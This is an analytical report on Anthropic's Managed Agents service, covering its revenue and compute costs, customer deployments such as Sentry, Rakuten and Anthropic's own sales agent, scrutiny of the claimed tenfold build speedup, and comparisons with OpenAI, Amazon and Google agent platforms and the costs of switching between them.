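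Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and it returned to an operating loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blamed computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity from its multi-year deals. Without share-based pay and charitable contributions, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter.

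A fairly small group of customers accounts for most of Anthropic's revenue. About 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, together supplying 74% of the total. More than 1,900 each brought in at least $1 million, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one of them could matter more than losing thousands of small developers.

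### How hosted agents could earn money

Usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the other 21%. Managed Agents presumably counts as usage-based, since Anthropic charges for tokens and running time. Routines mostly draw on subscriptions, so they bring in extra revenue only when a user buys credits or moves to a larger plan.

#### More tokens

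A long task uses far more tokens than a short conversation, and Morningstar and Sacra both see this as a source of growth. Sacra points out that a customer's spending can rise with the number, length and complexity of its tasks, even if it adds no users.

Anthropic's own plans depend on the same kind of work. In its IPO documents, the company describes a future in which millions of copies of Claude, which it calls "Virtual Collaborators", work at the same time on assignments that can last for weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

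Anthropic has plenty of room to grow outside programming. Rijo reports that people who use Claude Enterprise for work other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. At $1.84 each, 41 runs of the 90-minute build repair would cost about $75, and a company with enough broken builds could run that many in a day.

But cheaper models reduce what Anthropic earns per task. Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who switches has to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before. So far, usage has grown more than enough to make up for lower prices. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, even though price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million.

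More tokens also cost more to produce. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, both to develop models and to serve customers. Revenue was 1.72 times this amount, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Long agent runs could therefore raise revenue without raising profit much, especially while Anthropic must rent expensive capacity to serve them.

#### The hourly fee

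The fee of $0.08 an hour adds very little to Anthropic's revenue. To earn 1% of its third-quarter revenue from the fee, Anthropic would have needed to bill about 2.1 billion hours of running time, equivalent to about 960,000 sessions running nonstop all quarter.

The fee may be more useful for covering the cost of the containers. Sacra says the fee lets Anthropic sell the infrastructure alongside the model, but doesn't estimate how much it brings in.

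#### Customers who stay

Anthropic has promised to pay for computing capacity for much longer than its customers have promised to pay Anthropic. Its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion, of which about $70 billion is due in the year from October 2026. Customer contracts guarantee only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic brought in during the third quarter. Morningstar's analyst described the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

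Hosted agents could help close this gap. A company that sends single prompts to Claude can send the next one to another model, but it has more to move if it keeps its session histories, memory stores and credentials with Anthropic. This is an inference from how the service works. Anthropic presents the stored history as a convenience and the credential vault as protection against theft.

#### Claude Code's revenue

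trilogyai's *The Plumbing Wars* cites Anthropic's statement that Claude Code's run rate had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of 2026. This early figure covers all use of Claude Code and doesn't separate out routines or ultrareview. It shows that developers will pay for a coding agent, but most of them were probably using it on their own computers.

#### New liabilities

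Selling agents also brings legal risks. In the IPO documents, Anthropic warns that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the company that uses it, and whether the limits on liability in its contracts would hold up. Franzen also reports a warning that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with agents. A serious enough accident could cost more than insurers can cover.

### What customers have built

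The customers that Anthropic named in April mostly added an agent to a product their users already had. In Notion, a workspace for documents and projects, people can assign Claude tasks from a task board. Claude reads the related documents and meeting notes, then returns code, a presentation or a website for review. Anthropic reported in June that an early prototype had cut about twelve hours of work to twenty minutes, but it doesn't describe the work or say whether the twenty minutes included a person's review.

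Asana, which makes project-management software, used Managed Agents for AI Teammates, agents that pick up tasks and draft documents inside a project. Asana said the service sped up development "dramatically" but gave no figure.

Sentry already had an agent, Seer, that finds the cause of a bug. Its developers wanted the bug fixed as well, so Sentry connected Seer to a Claude agent that writes the fix and opens a pull request. One engineer built the connection. Sentry also reported that it no longer had to maintain its own infrastructure for the agent, which may be worth more over several years than a faster launch.

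Rakuten built separate agents for its product, sales, marketing and finance teams, each in about a week. Employees give the agents tasks in Slack or Microsoft Teams and get back spreadsheets, slides or small applications. Rakuten had previously built its own infrastructure. In Anthropic's *Q&A*, Rakuten's Yusuke Kaji said this was the right decision at the time because nobody else had done it. He said that running agents was no longer a core aim and that Rakuten's engineers could now work on other things.

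Anthropic has also published newer cases, such as *How ABC Legal turned every employee into a builder* (2026). ABC Legal, which delivers legal documents, gave Claude to 1,100 employees, and teams across the company began to automate their own work. The company then turned these scattered experiments into a managed group of specialised agents.

#### Every's shared agent

The company Every gave up its self-run agents in October. According to an AI-generated summary by ClawBeat, the agents used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Besides the crashes and expired tokens, conversations reset every day and several memory systems overlapped. The new agent, Every Agent, works in Slack and answers questions for the whole company.

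The summary contains no measurements of time or money saved, but it is still useful because Every had run the alternative itself. Several launch customers, by contrast, were comparing Managed Agents with a system they had never built.

#### Anthropic's own sales agent

Anthropic's sales team used Managed Agents to deal with a backlog of sales inquiries. Tens of thousands of people a month were filling in a form to ask about buying Claude, and some waited days for an answer. One engineer built the first version of a "buying agent" in a few weeks. The agent answers questions about prices and security, recommends a plan, and takes the customer to checkout or passes a larger deal to a salesperson.

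Carl Johnson, a sales development leader at Anthropic, reported the results in September. The agent holds thousands of conversations a day. The customers it passes along become sales opportunities more than twice as often as people who used the old form, and their deals close about five days sooner.

These results don't show that the agent persuades more people to buy. Customers choose whether to talk to the agent or a salesperson, so the people who choose the agent may differ from those who used the form. The agent also filters out simple enquiries before the conversion rate is calculated. Suppose 1,000 people used to fill in the form and 100 of them became opportunities, a rate of 10%. If the agent answers simple questions from 600 people and passes on the other 400, including the same 100, the rate rises to 25% even though the number of opportunities hasn't changed.

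The agent could still be a success, because 600 people would get an answer immediately and the sales team would have 600 fewer enquiries to handle. To find out whether it increases sales, Anthropic could randomly assign customers to the agent or the form and compare how much each whole group buys.

The account is more informative about the work that remains after launch. The team was on version 7 of the agent after about a week of internal testing and changed the prompt every week after the release. Sales staff edited the instructions directly in the Console, trying each change on a test version first. They found that explaining the agent's goal worked better than giving it a long list of rules.

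### Did teams really build agents ten times faster?

Anthropic put "10x faster" in the title of its launch announcement and stated that teams were already shipping at that speed.

 The evidence consists of statements from customers, and they measured different things:

| Customer | Reported gain | What the customer compared |
|---|---|---|
| Vibecode, which turns prompts into apps | At least 10 times quicker | How long its users need to set up infrastructure for an agent |
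| A company whose agent searches users' documents | 10 times less development time | Building with Managed Agents or writing a tool for every kind of question |
| A company with an agent that prepares people for meetings | 3 times faster | Building an agent ready for customers |
| Sentry and Atlassian | Weeks instead of months | Building a first integration, or agents inside an existing product |
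| Rakuten | About a week for each agent | No comparison given |

Only the second and third rows give a figure for how much faster development became, and the two figures differ by a factor of more than three. Vibecode's figure covers infrastructure setup, the part of development that Managed Agents replaces, so a large gain is unsurprising. On launch day, SiliconANGLE described the service more modestly, as shortening development from months to weeks.

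Managed Agents could make a whole project ten times faster by removing the infrastructure work, but only if that work took up at least 90% of the time. If an agent takes 12 weeks to build, with 8 spent on infrastructure and 4 on instructions, tools and testing, removing all the infrastructure work would cut the project to 4 weeks, making it three times as fast. Infrastructure may take up 90% of the time for a simple agent with demanding security needs, but a team that spends months testing its agent will gain much less.

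A team that would otherwise have built everything itself saves more than one that would have used the Agent SDK or another company's hosted service. Anthropic also chose which customers to quote in its announcement, and it was unlikely to include a team that struggled with the service.

A fair test would randomly assign similar teams to build the same agent with or without the service, then compare how long they took to get it to pass an agreed set of tests. Anthropic hasn't published such a test. The customers' accounts make it plausible that the service saves weeks of work, but they don't support a tenfold speedup as the typical result.

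### Rival services

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Agents API has a very similar design. A developer configures an agent, starts a session and attaches a vault of credentials. Like Anthropic, OpenAI gives code in its sandbox a placeholder instead of the real API key.

| | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI's Agents API |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for MCP servers | In a vault, matched by the server's address | In a vault, matched by the server's address |
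| If several credentials match | The service uses the vault listed first | The developer can specify which credential to use |
| API keys for code in the sandbox | A placeholder | A placeholder |
| Where the proxy inserts the real key | In headers and the body, unless the developer turns one off | In a request header |
| Placeholders in a customer's own sandbox | The customer must provide a proxy | Not supported |

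The two services share some weaknesses. Neither can use a placeholder to calculate a signature. In OpenAI's service, a developer who replaces a leaked API key in the vault also has to start a new session, because existing sandboxes keep the old key. Deleting a credential doesn't stop a running session or cancel the key with the company that issued it.

#### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google sell Claude through their clouds and also compete with Anthropic to host agents. Amazon made Bedrock AgentCore generally available in October 2025. At that time, customers supplied their own agent code, built with the framework and model they chose, and Amazon provided isolated sessions, memory and credential management. Google's service, called Vertex AI Agent Engine in 2025, also hosted agents built with any of several open frameworks and could store their sessions and memories.

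This approach gives the customer more choice, but the customer has to maintain the harness. It suits a company that already keeps its data with Amazon or Google and wants to use several models, while Managed Agents suits one that has settled on Claude and would rather not write its own agent loop.

Anthropic also depends on these rivals. Sacra notes that Google is an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest computing suppliers, with a hosting commitment of at least $121 billion. If a customer moves an agent from Managed Agents to Amazon's or Google's service but keeps using Claude, Anthropic loses the hourly fee and some control over the customer but still earns money from the model.

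### How hard is it to leave?

The similarity between Anthropic's and OpenAI's services makes switching easier to plan. A developer who understands sessions and vaults in one can find the equivalents in the other. But the two APIs use different requests and field names, so an application written for one won't run on the other without changes. If the team behind the build-repair agent wanted to move to OpenAI, it would face roughly this work:

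| What the team has | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | Copy the text, then test and adjust it for the new model |
| MCP servers | Connect them again, since both services support the standard |
| Its own application | Rewrite the parts that send requests and handle events |
| Stored credentials | Enter them again, because neither API returns secret values |
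| Memory stores | Copy the text files and check that the new agent can use them |
| Past sessions | Download the histories, and probably restart any unfinished work |

Most of this might take a few days for one agent with two credentials. A company that stores credentials for 10,000 users would find it much harder, because it might have to ask many of them to reconnect their accounts. Testing the new model could also take a long time, whichever service the company chose.

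Similar features therefore make the application easier to rewrite but do little about stored data or testing. A team can prepare for a move by keeping its instructions, tests and original credentials in its own systems and regularly copying important session histories. Some of this preparation also helps customers who plan to stay with Claude, because even moving to Anthropic's self-hosted version requires them to create their agents again.

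Companies do switch providers when they have a strong enough reason. Sacra cites a Forbes report from November that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. It isn't clear whether Spellbook used Managed Agents. The case shows a conflict in Anthropic's strategy, because the company sells tools to software makers and also competes with them.

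Anthropic answers that everyone gets the same tools. In the Sequoia Capital interview, its platform leaders argued that nobody knows what form AI products will take next, so the best plan is a strong set of building blocks that both Anthropic and its customers can use. That may reassure a customer who worries about missing features, but it wouldn't have helped Spellbook, whose problem was a rival product.

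Price is another reason to keep an alternative ready. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* described AI use as still partly subsidised and predicted that investors would end the subsidy. Anthropic's token prices have fallen since April, so the prediction hasn't come true yet. If it does, customers who find it hard to leave will have the least power to negotiate.

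### What happens to agent start-ups?

Before April, many start-ups sold the parts that Managed Agents now includes. Product Impact Pod's *Anthropic Is No Longer a Model Company* names LangChain, CrewAI and Dust among the companies whose software connects applications to several models. It predicted that they would emphasize working with many models more, because Anthropic can connect its own service more closely to Claude. It also predicted that this would be harder to sell than a claim to be the best way to build agents.

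That was a commentator's forecast, and it doesn't show what those companies have done since. Coder does make this argument for its own agent.

Other infrastructure companies, such as Daytona, Modal and Vercel, rent out sandboxes for use with Managed Agents. They can earn money from the same customers as Anthropic, but Anthropic controls the connection and offers its own sandbox as the default.

trilogyai describes two possible outcomes. Companies may come to prefer neutral platforms that work with any model, which is how it sees Microsoft's strategy, or they may buy the model and the infrastructure together, as Anthropic hopes. It considers Managed Agents an easy choice for teams already committed to Claude and expects the answer for others to vary by industry. Much may depend on how often the best model changes. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work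 between them after new releases. A start-up that makes those moves easy has something to sell that Anthropic has little reason to offer.
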